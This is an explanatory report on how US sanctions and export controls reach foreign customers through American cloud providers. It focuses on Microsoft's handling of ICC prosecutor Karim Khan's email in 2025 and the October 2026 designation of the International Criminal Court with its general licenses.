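# Sanctions Cutoffs by US Cloud Providers and Washington's Power to Halt AI Abroad

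## How US law reaches customers abroad through cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computing over the internet, including email, file storage, office software, servers and, increasingly, access to artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest are American, and their customers include ministries, hospitals, oil companies and courts all over the world. When a refinery in India or a court in The Hague rents its email, the provider owns the machines and software that deliver it. The provider must obey the law of the country where it is incorporated and of the other places where it does business. If one of those governments forbids it to serve the customer, the email stops, even if the customer has broken no law at home and that government has no authority there. A cutoff, meaning a provider's suspension or termination of a customer's access to its services, can result from European Union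 sanctions as well as US law, because the big American firms have subsidiaries in Europe. But the United States has by far the most legal power over these firms, through economic sanctions, which depend on who the customer is, and export controls, which depend mainly on what the provider is supplying.

### From emergency to designation

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the President must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or largely abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. *Presidential authorities*, the section of the U.S. Code that holds the Act's main powers, then lets the President regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, provided that the person dealing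 or the property is under US jurisdiction. The President must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it afterwards, but can begin without a vote. An emergency can last for many years. Presidents renewed the one over Zimbabwe, declared in March 2003, every year up to 2022.

An executive order turns the power into a sanctions programme. It describes the threat, sets the criteria for choosing targets and authorises the Secretary of State or the Secretary of the Treasury to choose them. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that administers sanctions, then runs the programme. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) sorts the usual criteria into conduct, status (such as a post in a certain government) and derivative ties (such as acting for a sanctioned person or giving one material support). Some programmes,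 such as those for Cuba and North Korea, instead cover a whole territory, and a provider must turn away customers there even if they aren't on any list.

Designation means placing a person or organisation on OFAC's main sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. US persons must then stop dealing with the listed party and block, or freeze, any of its property that they hold. Property has a very wide meaning. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), which carry out Executive Order 14203 of February 2025, include "services of any nature whatsoever" and contracts of every kind, so an email subscription counts as property, just as a bank balance does. The target gets no warning, and sanctions orders commonly include a finding that prior notice would let the target move its money first. The duty to block starts when a US person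 learns of the listing or when the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is earlier. A company that blocks property has ten business days to report it to OFAC.

The 50 percent rule also blocks any entity that is not itself on the list if listed parties, individually or together, own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. A company is therefore blocked if two listed shareholders own 30 and 25 percent of it, but not if its only listed shareholder owns 49 percent. A listed person who controls a company without owning half of it does not trigger the rule, although many programmes let the government designate such a company separately. The rule is awkward for cloud providers to apply because they know much more about their customers' names and billing addresses than about who owns those customers.

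Licenses permit some dealings that sanctions would otherwise prohibit. A general license is published and lets anyone who meets its terms carry out stated dealings without applying. A specific license covers only the applicant, and OFAC decides requests case by case. Many general licenses only give people time to end their dealings. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), for example, gave people until 12:01 a.m. on 17 September to wind down dealings with certain persons blocked on 18 August 2026. Others permit a category of activity for as long as the sanctions programme lasts. The International Criminal Court regulations of July 2025 included permissions for legal services, emergency medical care and medicines, among other things, but none for email or office software.

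### Who has to obey

US sanctions bind all US persons, a term that covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. Unlike a branch, a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law, and most sanctions programmes do not bind it directly. But OFAC's rules on Cuba and Iran also apply to foreign companies that US persons own or control, and its North Korea rules apply to those that US financial institutions own or control.

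Executive Order 14203 went further and counted every foreign subsidiary and employee of a US company as a US person. The order allows sanctions only against foreign persons, so this definition shields the subsidiaries from being sanctioned themselves. Keith and Moraitou-Politzi (2025), writing for the advocacy group Human Rights First, describe it as an apparent response to American technology firms whose European subsidiaries supplied the court's prosecutors. They doubt that it helps, because the firms' real risk was being penalised for serving someone under sanctions, and the wider definition exposes their subsidiaries to that penalty.

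A subsidiary outside the definition can still break US law by causing someone else to break it. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice warn foreign companies in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) that they may not cause US persons to violate sanctions, "wittingly or unwittingly". In one example that resembles cloud computing, a customer of Swedbank Latvia, a subsidiary of a Swedish bank, logged in to its online banking from an internet address in a sanctioned territory and sent payments that passed through US banks. Swedbank Latvia paid $3,430,900 to settle 386 apparent violations of the sanctions on Crimea.

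A cloud subsidiary runs the same risk whenever it uses its American parent's servers, code or engineers, and Microsoft has already paid penalties for this. In April 2023 OFAC (2023) announced a $2,980,265.86 settlement with the company and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries. According to the law firm Orrick (2023), the case involved 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which the group used systems in the United States and Ireland to sell and activate software for blocked persons and for users in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea. A parallel Commerce Department penalty brought the total to about $3.3 million. The *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) from Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, adds that staff of the Russian subsidiary caused the Irish one to make improper deals on seven occasions.

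Companies with no American owner, staff or servers have no direct duty to obey US sanctions. Washington reaches them through secondary sanctions, which threaten non-US companies with penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party. A bank can lose its accounts in the United States, and other firms can be added to the sanctions list. OFAC notes that even programmes without explicit secondary sanctions have nearly always allowed it to designate foreigners for material support. A European host that takes on a customer dropped by an American provider therefore risks penalties itself, though the risk is usually small where a general license would let a US person do the same work.

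### Penalties and over-compliance

IEEPA caps the civil penalty for each violation at the greater of a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the fixed sum to $377,700, effective 15 January 2025. The sum has not changed since, because a government shutdown left no inflation figure for October 2025 and *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memorandum (Vought, 2026), directed agencies to keep the old amounts. Civil liability is strict, so a company may have to pay even if it had no reason to know that it was barred from serving the customer. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

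A provider that goes on charging a designated organisation $1,000 a month for a year earns $12,000, but if OFAC treated each invoice as a violation, the maximum penalty would be just over $4.5 million. Actual settlements are usually far smaller. In 2023, Microsoft paid OFAC less than one percent of its statutory maximum of about $404.6 million, partly because it had reported itself. But a compliance department has to plan for the maximum penalty, and it loses little by being too strict.

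IEEPA gives providers a further reason to cut customers off. It protects anyone who acts in good faith under its rules from liability in court, so a customer whose provider cut it off by honest mistake will find it hard to win damages in the United States. A court in Dublin or Amsterdam has no duty to honour that protection. A provider that keeps a customer by honest mistake has no comparable protection. To avoid legal risk, providers therefore over-comply, which means they cut off more customers or services than the law requires. This makes the legal text an unreliable guide to what a provider will do, because it sets only the minimum that a provider must stop, and the provider's lawyers decide how much more to stop.

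### The exemptions for communication and information

Two of the limits Congress wrote into IEEPA sound as if they were made for the internet. The President may not regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve a transfer of anything of value. The President also may not stop the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples are publications, films, photographs, compact disks, artworks and news wire feeds.

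In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on these exemptions to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. But TikTok was free to its users, who posted their own speech on it. An organisation that rents email for 500 staff is in a weaker position, because its payment transfers something of value and much of the traffic is business correspondence rather than personal communication. The informational exemption covers the messages and documents more naturally than the hosting, security updates and technical support that the provider sells with them. OFAC's Iran regulations explicitly exclude from the exemption transactions connected with exporting controlled software or leasing telecommunications capacity for carrying data.

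OFAC's licensing practice also suggests that the statute does not protect all communications services. In March 2025 OFAC reissued a general license for telecommunications, mail and certain internet-based communications involving Ansarallah, the Yemeni movement better known as the Houthis. Nobody would need that license if the statute already protected all such services. A customer could still argue in court that cutting off its email burdens exempt communication "indirectly". The TikTok rulings would help that customer, and would also help anyone opposing the use of IEEPA to halt AI generally. But the argument takes months to win, and the customer has no email in the meantime.

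### Export controls and the is-informed letter

Export controls do not require a declared emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries, recipients or uses. The rules still apply after an item leaves the country, so a dealer in Dubai who ships a controlled American product on to Iran needs a license for that shipment too. In most cases, a foreign-made product also needs a license if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. The rules also cover some products made with American technology, even if the products contain none. In 2023, the hard disk maker Seagate paid $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei that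 fell under such a rule.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For cloud services, it is still disputed whether a foreigner who only uses a computer or model remotely has received an export.

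Commerce normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use a private "is-informed" letter to notify a single company that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), traces this power to a provision of ECRA on activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used it fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In August 2022, for example, it told the chip designer Nvidia that sales of its best AI processors to China immediately required a license, and it published broad restrictions that October. The government does not release the letters, so customers learn of one only if the company tells them. Just Security considers ECRA the most likely basis for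 the order that made Anthropic, an American AI developer, take two models offline in June 2026.

A designation is public, names its target and comes with a procedure for getting off the list. An is-informed letter goes to the supplier, so the affected customer may have no document to challenge. The two routes can overlap, and an OFAC license does not replace one that Commerce requires.

### What a provider can switch off

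The smallest step is to block one user's account. An administrator changes a setting in the sign-in system, and new logins fail within minutes. An open session may last until its temporary credential expires, usually after about an hour in Microsoft's systems, unless the administrator revokes it sooner. The mailbox still exists, and colleagues notice only that the person has stopped replying.

Suspending a tenancy is far more drastic. A tenancy is the walled-off part of a cloud service that belongs to one customer, with all its users, mail, files and settings. Staff lose access to all of it at about the same time, and often to outside services that use the same login, such as payroll or travel booking. Under its standard terms, Microsoft keeps a customer's data for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can copy it out, then deletes it. That promise assumes an ordinary ending,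 in which Microsoft is free to let the customer back in.

Software that runs on the customer's own computers fails more slowly. Subscription programs contact the provider periodically to confirm payment. Microsoft's desktop office programs work for about a month without such a check, then stop letting users edit documents. The files stay on the customer's disks throughout. Older software bought outright keeps working, but after months or years without security updates it becomes dangerous to use.

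A provider can shut down rented servers in minutes. The effects spread further than those of losing email, because the customer may run its website, its billing or a service for its own customers on those servers. The disks normally survive the shutdown for a while; Amazon's cloud business keeps a closed account's content for 90 days. Access to an AI model over the internet is the quickest to withdraw. The provider cancels the customer's access key, or rejects requests from a whole country, and the next request fails. The model stays on the provider's machines, so the customer has no copy to run, unlike someone who has downloaded the parameters of an open-weight model and can run it without the developer.

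It is legally unclear whether a cloud provider may return a blocked customer's stored data. OFAC explains that blocked property still belongs to the blocked person, but nobody may transfer it, withdraw it or otherwise deal in it. The rules were plainly written with bank accounts in mind. Their long list of kinds of property includes bills of lading and ships but not data, though it ends with a catch-all for anything "tangible or intangible". A provider could reasonably argue that returning a customer's own documents is an exempt export of information, but a cautious one will neither delete the data nor hand it over until OFAC issues a license.

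### An invented example: the Linden Commission

Suppose the Linden Commission, an imaginary European body with 300 staff in Vienna, keeps its email on servers near Dublin under a contract with the Irish subsidiary of a US cloud company. One morning in Washington, OFAC adds the commission to its sanctions list. That afternoon, the cloud company's screening software matches the commission's name to the list, and a lawyer confirms the match.

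The American parent must immediately stop supplying the commission with anything, including whatever its engineers and systems in the United States contribute to the Irish service. The subsidiary's obligations depend on the sanctions programme, and the location of the servers makes almost no difference. If the executive order defines US persons as Executive Order 14203 does, the subsidiary must stop too. Under a more usual definition, it may in principle continue if it can run the commission's email without help from the parent or work by any American citizen on its staff. Few subsidiaries could manage that. If the login system, software updates or night-shift support comes from the United States, continuing the service causes the parent to violate sanctions, and the subsidiary is liable for that.

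A general license for winding down would give the commission perhaps a month to move its mail elsewhere. Without one, its staff could lose access the same evening. Under the 50 percent rule, a publishing company that the commission wholly owns would also lose its service. The commission could sue the subsidiary in Dublin for breach of contract, and the judge there would have to decide whether American law excuses an Irish company from its obligations.

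If OFAC lists only the commission's president, a provider might still suspend other accounts. Sanctions orders typically forbid services "to, or for the benefit of" a listed person, and the provider might wonder whether the secretary's mailbox, or the case files that the president reads, benefits the president. The order's wording supports both a narrow reading, under which the provider suspends one mailbox, and a more cautious one, under which it suspends 300.

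### Stopping a service and obtaining data

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, is a separate US law that often comes up in the same discussions. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control in response to valid legal process, wherever they store it. Congress passed it in March 2018, resolving a case then before the Supreme Court in which Microsoft had refused to comply with a 2013 warrant from prosecutors for a customer's emails stored in Dublin.

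The CLOUD Act lets the US government seek customer data through warrants, court orders and subpoenas in individual investigations. It gives the government no power to stop a service, so the customer's email keeps running, and the customer may never learn of the request. Sanctions and export controls, by contrast, cut off service, usually without involving a judge beforehand, and the government doesn't need to see any of the customer's messages.

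The two powers also call for different defences. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, a provider served with a warrant cannot hand over anything readable, but it can still close the account. A second copy of the mail with an unconnected European host would preserve the customer's access to it after a cutoff, but would not stop American prosecutors from obtaining the first copy.

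## Microsoft and the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025

In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, but not the court itself. Microsoft, the American company that supplied the court's email, had to work out what the sanctions meant for Khan's mailbox. This was the last of the problems imagined for the Linden Commission.

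The court, which has 125 member states, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, but never ratified it, and Israel is not a member either. But the court claims jurisdiction over crimes that citizens of non-member states commit on a member's territory, so its prosecutors could investigate American troops in Afghanistan and Israeli leaders over Gaza.

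### From the arrest warrants to the mailbox

In November 2024, at Khan's request, a panel of ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reason to believe the two had committed war crimes by restricting humanitarian aid to Gaza and intentionally targeting civilians, which Israeli officials deny.

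On 6 February 2025, within three weeks of returning to the White House, President Trump issued Executive Order 14203, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*. It declared a national emergency over any attempt by the court to investigate or prosecute Americans, or the citizens of allies that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The order's annex named only Khan, so his property was blocked from the start. The order also let the Secretary of State add other foreigners, including anyone who gave a blocked person "technological support". In 2020, Trump's first administration had sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her deputies over the Afghanistan investigation. President Biden lifted those sanctions the following year.

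Khan lost his mailbox some time in the next three months. The public learned of it on 15 May 2025, when the Associated Press (AP) published *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), which drew on interviews with current and former court officials, lawyers and human rights advocates. Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had been forced to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts. The court's lawyers had warned its American employees that they risked arrest if they went home to visit family, and six senior officials had left because of the sanctions. Two human rights organisations in the United States had stopped working with the court, and employees at one had stopped answering the court's emails. Microsoft did not reply to Quell's request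 for comment, and a spokesperson for the court and Khan declined to comment.

### Who closed the account

Microsoft told the trade magazine Data News that it had not blocked Khan and that the court had moved his email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. A few days after the AP report, the company confirmed to iBestuur, a Dutch website, that a sanctioned official had lost access to its services. Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade* notes that Microsoft did not clarify whether this concerned only a private account. Members of the Dutch parliament asked their government to find out more.

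Microsoft's Danish office published the company's fullest statement. It said Microsoft had been in touch with the court since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists the same thing, but heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* notes that he would not discuss how Khan had lost his access. According to Techzine, the company also refused to explain what it meant by "disconnection", and the court did not answer questions.

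The AP's sources told Quell that Khan had lost his email. Smith replied that the court as a whole had kept its service, which the sources had not disputed. Microsoft conceded that Khan had been disconnected while under sanctions and that it had taken part in the discussions beforehand. The disagreement is over who closed the account. Court staff blamed Microsoft, while Data News reported that the court itself decided to move Khan to Proton.

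Later reporting did not settle the matter. *Europe's Growing Fear* (Satariano and Smialek, 2025), a New York Times article, reported that Microsoft suspended Khan's court account soon after the order, but the article's summary uses the softer wording "helped suspend".

Almost all of these statements are consistent with Microsoft telling the court that it could no longer serve Khan, and the court's own administrators then closing his account, as a customer's administrators normally can. But Microsoft's published statement is equally consistent with its own staff blocking the account after talking to the court. If the court closed the account, nobody outside knows whether it acted freely or because Microsoft had threatened to suspend everyone at the court. The exact date and what happened to Khan's old messages are also unknown.

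Neither side's evidence is strong. The court staff spoke anonymously and may not have known who had changed the setting. Microsoft knows what happened, but it had European customers to reassure and has declined to explain further, citing customer confidentiality. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025), a legal scholar's survey of such cases, calls the episode an ambiguous precedent, with "facts contested, risk perceived". European governments took the risk seriously anyway. Casper Klynge, a former diplomat who has also worked for Microsoft, told the Times that the case was the "smoking gun" many Europeans had been looking for.

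It is also hard to tell how much damage the lost mailbox did, because Khan stepped aside at almost the same time as the AP report. According to heise online's *Criminal Court*, he did so during a United Nations investigation into allegations of sexual misconduct. He denies the allegations. The court removed him in July 2026, and PBS News' *Karim Khan* page attributes his departure to the same allegations.

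### What the order required of Microsoft

Section 3 of the order prohibits providing goods or services "by, to, or for the benefit of" a blocked person, and it overrides existing contracts. The order defines a US person so broadly that Microsoft could not avoid the prohibition by serving Khan from Ireland. Microsoft could still serve the court, however. Khan does not own the court, so the 50 percent rule did not extend the block to it, and his roughly 900 colleagues could go on using the same system.

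It is debatable whether Khan's work mailbox was a service to Khan. The court had signed the contract, paid the bills and decided who got an account, so one could argue that Microsoft's only customer was the court and that the mailbox belonged to the prosecutor's office, much like the prosecutor's desk. But Khan used it to send and receive his messages, and a lawyer would struggle to argue that he got no benefit from it.

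OFAC's general guidance on unlisted organisations with a listed officer supports the cautious view. US persons may deal with such an organisation but should not deal with the officer, for example by entering into a contract the officer has signed. A company following this advice would keep serving the court and stop serving Khan, as Microsoft says it did. There is no sign that Microsoft tried to invoke IEEPA's exemption for personal communication, which does not fit a paid work account well.

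Trump's order also removed IEEPA's usual exception for donations of food, clothing and medicine to blocked persons, and court staff joked that they could not lend Khan a pen.

Section 1(b) of the order allowed licenses. OFAC's July 2025 regulations incorporated six general licenses, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement ICC-related EO 14203* (2025). None was for email, so Microsoft would have needed a specific license to keep Khan's account open. It has not disclosed whether it applied for one, and it would have had to stop serving him until OFAC granted it.

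Microsoft or the court could perhaps have acted more narrowly by locking Khan out but leaving the mailbox, with all its case correspondence, to a deputy who was not yet on the sanctions list. They may have done so, since "disconnection" would describe that well. Either way, closing one account out of about 900 was far from the most drastic response available, and based on the text of the order it looks more like ordinary compliance than over-compliance.

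The British banks are a clearer example of caution by companies that the order generally did not bind. They still risked designation themselves if they gave Khan financial support, and providing a current account might have counted. Proton took a similar risk when it accepted Khan as a customer.

The prosecutor's office relied on other American products besides email. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, describes a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the Chicago company Relativity for software to store and analyse evidence, and a second evidence system from a Boston company. The order's ban on services for Khan's benefit also applied to those suppliers.

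Accounts differ on how badly the court suffered. A lawyer for Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court, told Quell that the investigation of atrocities in Sudan had stopped. Several months later, Benjamin Thorne, a legal academic at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that work in the prosecutor's office had slowed in the first few months because nobody knew what the sanctions prohibited, but that investigations had continued. Iverson's lawyer was asking a judge for relief and had reason to stress the harm, but Iverson, unlike Thorne, had first-hand knowledge of the Sudan case. The accounts may differ only because they describe different times.

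### Microsoft's new reading of the law

By June 2025 Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company merely provides a technical platform and that the customer decides which of its employees may use it, the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported. Under this reading, Microsoft would no longer intervene in a case like Khan's, according to heise online. The company also told the Times that it had changed its policy to protect customers in similar situations. In line with that change, Microsoft did not shut the email accounts of four ICC judges whom the administration sanctioned that June, *European leaders worry they're too reliant on U.S. tech* reports.

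The order's text did not change between February and June. If Microsoft could lawfully carry the judges' email in June, it is difficult to see why it could not have carried Khan's in February, unless his account differed in some way that isn't public. Microsoft's change in approach suggests that it had more discretion than it first thought, or that reading the order cautiously had become more politically damaging. At the time, its sales staff were promising European governments that it would resist orders to suspend their services.

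The new reading may be wrong, though. Microsoft's servers still deliver a blocked judge's messages, whoever created the account, and the words "for the benefit of" contain no exception for platforms. OFAC has not publicly endorsed the argument, and Microsoft could still face a penalty if it is wrong. But the reading does move the decision to the court's administrators in The Hague, who are generally not US persons and have no direct duty to enforce American sanctions against their own judges.

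It also works only while the customer itself is not on the sanctions list. In October 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that nothing prevented the company from continuing to serve the court. The court nevertheless confirmed the same month that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. On 9 October 2026, the US government announced sanctions on the court itself.

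### The judges' private accounts

After sanctioning four judges in June 2025, the administration added the two deputy prosecutors and two more judges in August and another two judges in December, all over the Gaza and Afghanistan cases. That brought the total to eleven people, including Khan. Quell (2026) put the total at about thirteen by July 2026 in *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*, and reported in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) that two more senior staff members were added late that summer.

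Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was in the August group because of her part in the Afghanistan case. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that her Amazon account closed, her credit card stopped working and her Microsoft-hosted email no longer loaded. She and her colleagues also struggled to exchange currency and send money to their families. Prost called each problem a small annoyance but said that together they were "paralysing" (*Executive Order 14203*, an encyclopedia article).

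Whittaker does not specify whether the email was Prost's court account or a private one. If it was the court account, Microsoft did not follow its new policy. The policy would not have applied to a private account, because there would be no employer to decide who should have access.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge living in the Netherlands, was also in the August group. He told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia, an American travel site, cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, citing the sanctions. Guillou had committed no offence in France or the Netherlands, and Expedia was the only American party to the booking. *How the American Cloud Rules Over Europe* (2026) presents his experience as a discovery that American firms have a near-monopoly on digital services in Europe.

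These cutoffs raise fewer legal doubts than Khan's because Prost and Guillou were the companies' own customers, whereas Khan got his email through the court, which was not on the sanctions list. Once the judges were listed, Amazon had little choice. A European bank that refuses them an ordinary account or a transfer in euros usually goes beyond what American law directly requires of it, but the effect on the judges is the same. A card on an American payment network may also fail even when the bank that issued it is willing to serve them.

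### The lawsuits in American courts

Neither Microsoft nor any other large provider challenged the order in court over Khan's account. The lawsuits came from people who worked with the prosecutor and feared prosecution. They relied mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech.

Iverson, the prosecutor on the Sudan case, won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025. The protection covered only him, and any American colleague who wanted the same had to sue separately. Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, had already sued in Maine that April. Smith helps the court investigate crimes against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan works on the Taliban's treatment of women in Afghanistan, so neither was involved in the cases that had angered Trump. In July 2025 the judge barred the government, while the case continued,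 from punishing them for communicating with the court.

On 28 September 2026 the same court refused to dismiss their suit. According to *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represents them, the judge saw "a strong likelihood" that the order had violated their rights. The judge also wrote that, on the plaintiffs' reasonable interpretation, the order was "incompatible" with IEEPA. The second point could matter more to cloud providers, because a company that sells email may find it hard to present a mailbox as its own speech but could benefit from a ruling that the President had exceeded the statute. The Maine case has not reached a final judgment.

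On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat that he saw in the court, including sanctions on organisations that work with it. Two days later two human rights groups filed a five-count suit in New York, according to *Activists accuse Trump of chilling free speech with ICC sanctions* (Russell, 2026). In October Judge Jesse Furman barred the government from sanctioning two US-based groups over their work with the court. He cited a case that two law professors had brought in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*. The Center for Constitutional Rights' page *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al* describes another suit, whose lead plaintiff is the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation.

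In the broadest ruling, in November 2026, a federal judge found that the sanctions violated the First Amendment and barred the government from punishing Americans who engage with the ICC. Hurowitz (2026) emphasises in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory* that this ruling protects all Americans, whereas earlier ones protected only the people who sued. The bar is permanent, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), although a higher court could still overturn it.

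In June 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the administration in a related case and allowed sanctions on a United Nations official to take effect, according to the ACLJ's *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect*, a statement by a conservative legal group that had supported the government. Even a free-speech victory may not restore anyone's email. An American lawyer can now send Prost a legal memorandum with much less fear of prosecution, but Amazon would need a different ruling, or a license, before it could safely sell to her.

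## The sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, October 2026

On Friday 9 October 2026, OFAC added the International Criminal Court to its sanctions list. For the previous twenty months, American suppliers had been able to tell the court that sanctions applied to some of its officials but not to the court itself. Microsoft's argument that it merely supplied the court with a platform depended on that difference. Once the court was on the list, supplying the platform was prohibited without a license.

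The court's entry in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) is a few lines long and gives its street address in The Hague, its founding date of 1 July 2002 and its Dutch VAT number. The administration used an existing executive order to designate the court. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, cites a State Department fact sheet that bases the designation on section 1(a)(ii)(A) of Executive Order 14203. That clause covers foreigners who have directly taken part in the court's efforts to investigate or prosecute Americans or the citizens of protected allies. The government had already used the order against 17 people and organisations. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) notes that they included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan.

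Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the sanctions in a video, saying they would cut off the court's resources and cripple "its ability to operate against us". Lee's (2026) AP report, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, also quotes him: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The earlier sanctions had put pressure on individual judges and prosecutors, but Rubio was now openly aiming to end the court, or at least to make its member states fear for its survival.

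The sanctions had a broad legal effect. The 2025 order also binds the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so an American-owned hotel in The Hague must comply just as fully as a bank in New York. DAWN (2026), a campaign group that is suing the administration, said the government was claiming the power to jail Americans for up to 20 years for representing a victim, submitting evidence or handling the court's payroll. The November 2026 ruling that protects Americans who engage with the court should help those who represent victims or submit evidence, but a payroll contractor has a weaker claim to be exercising free speech.

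### The six-month license

Along with the designation, OFAC issued four general licenses, numbered 13 to 16. Without them, every American supplier would have had to stop work that day.

The six-month period mentioned in most news reports comes from License 13, "Authorizing Certain Transactions Involving the International Criminal Court", which those reports describe in two ways. Lee wrote that US companies and individuals had six months to wind down their business with the court, while Xinhua described a 180-day permission for activities needed to keep the court operating. A supplier such as the American-owned hotel could keep taking bookings for witnesses if the license covers normal operations, but should be ending its contract if the license only allows a wind-down.

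Xinhua's version looks closer to the government's own account. According to the State Department's fact sheet, the 180 days were meant to give the court's member countries time to show "meaningful progress" towards resolving US concerns about the court. That makes the period a deadline for negotiation, and the court has to keep working in the meantime to be worth negotiating over. OFAC also often puts "winding down" in a license's title when that is all the license permits, and the title of License 13 does not include those words. Under both versions, most American business with the court has to end if nothing changes.

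Counting from 9 October, 180 days run out on 7 April 2027. OFAC often extends licenses of this kind, so the date could move.

Licenses 15 and 16 are narrower. License 15 covers pension payments. The court's staff belong to the United Nations pension fund, which is based in New York, so a designation without this license could have blocked the pensions of people whom the administration had never accused of anything. License 16 covers certain transactions related to some of the detainees the court holds in The Hague.

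### What License 14 keeps running

License 14 covers "Certain Transactions Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software Involving the International Criminal Court". Enterprise software ordinarily means the programs an organisation uses to operate, such as those for email, document management, accounting and personnel records. OFAC had given no permission of this kind in 2025, when Microsoft had to decide what to do about Karim Khan's mailbox.

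A Dutch newspaper drew attention to the license later in October. *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays the newspaper's findings. The license, which has no end date, lets American IT companies continue to supply, develop and maintain enterprise software for the court. They may also carry out financial transactions through the court's blocked bank accounts, presumably so that the court can pay them.

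This account is second-hand, and Russia has its own dispute with the court, which is seeking the Russian president's arrest. But the description fits the title that OFAC published, and Xinhua also lists an exemption for information technology services. Sputnik's claim that Washington arranged the exemption privately is less convincing, since OFAC announced the license on its website on the day of the designation, although Rubio gave it no prominence.

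*‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, an AP report (Quell, 2026), describes the sanctions as cutting the court off from American technology companies, US financial services and the use of dollars. According to Sputnik, however, much of the technology may continue indefinitely, while ordinary purchases may continue only until April. Since the Khan affair, European governments had worried most about a software cutoff, and Washington chose not to carry out that threat.

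Asked why, a State Department spokesperson told the Dutch newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions where these serve American economic and security interests. On the economic side, American cloud services would have been harder to sell in Europe if 900 people in The Hague had lost their email at once. There could be an intelligence interest too, because American investigators can use the CLOUD Act to seek data from a US provider but not from a European host with no US ties. Nothing public shows that this influenced the decision.

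License 14 reveals more about Washington's power over digital services than the designation does. The government can put an organisation on the sanctions list and then choose which services the organisation may keep. It can allow accounting software but not banking, or set different end dates for email and travel bookings. OFAC can also amend or revoke a general license at any time without first going to court, so if the ICC relies on License 14 for email, it can keep that service only as long as Washington permits it.

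License 14 permits American companies to serve the court but does not require them to, so a supplier that finds the work too risky or too much trouble can still leave. OFAC's general licenses also usually cover only the blocked persons they name. If License 14 follows that pattern, it would not help a judge who is personally under sanctions when Amazon closes the judge's private account. The effect on the judge's work account is less clear, because the license would cover the court's software but the earlier ban on services for the judge's benefit would remain.

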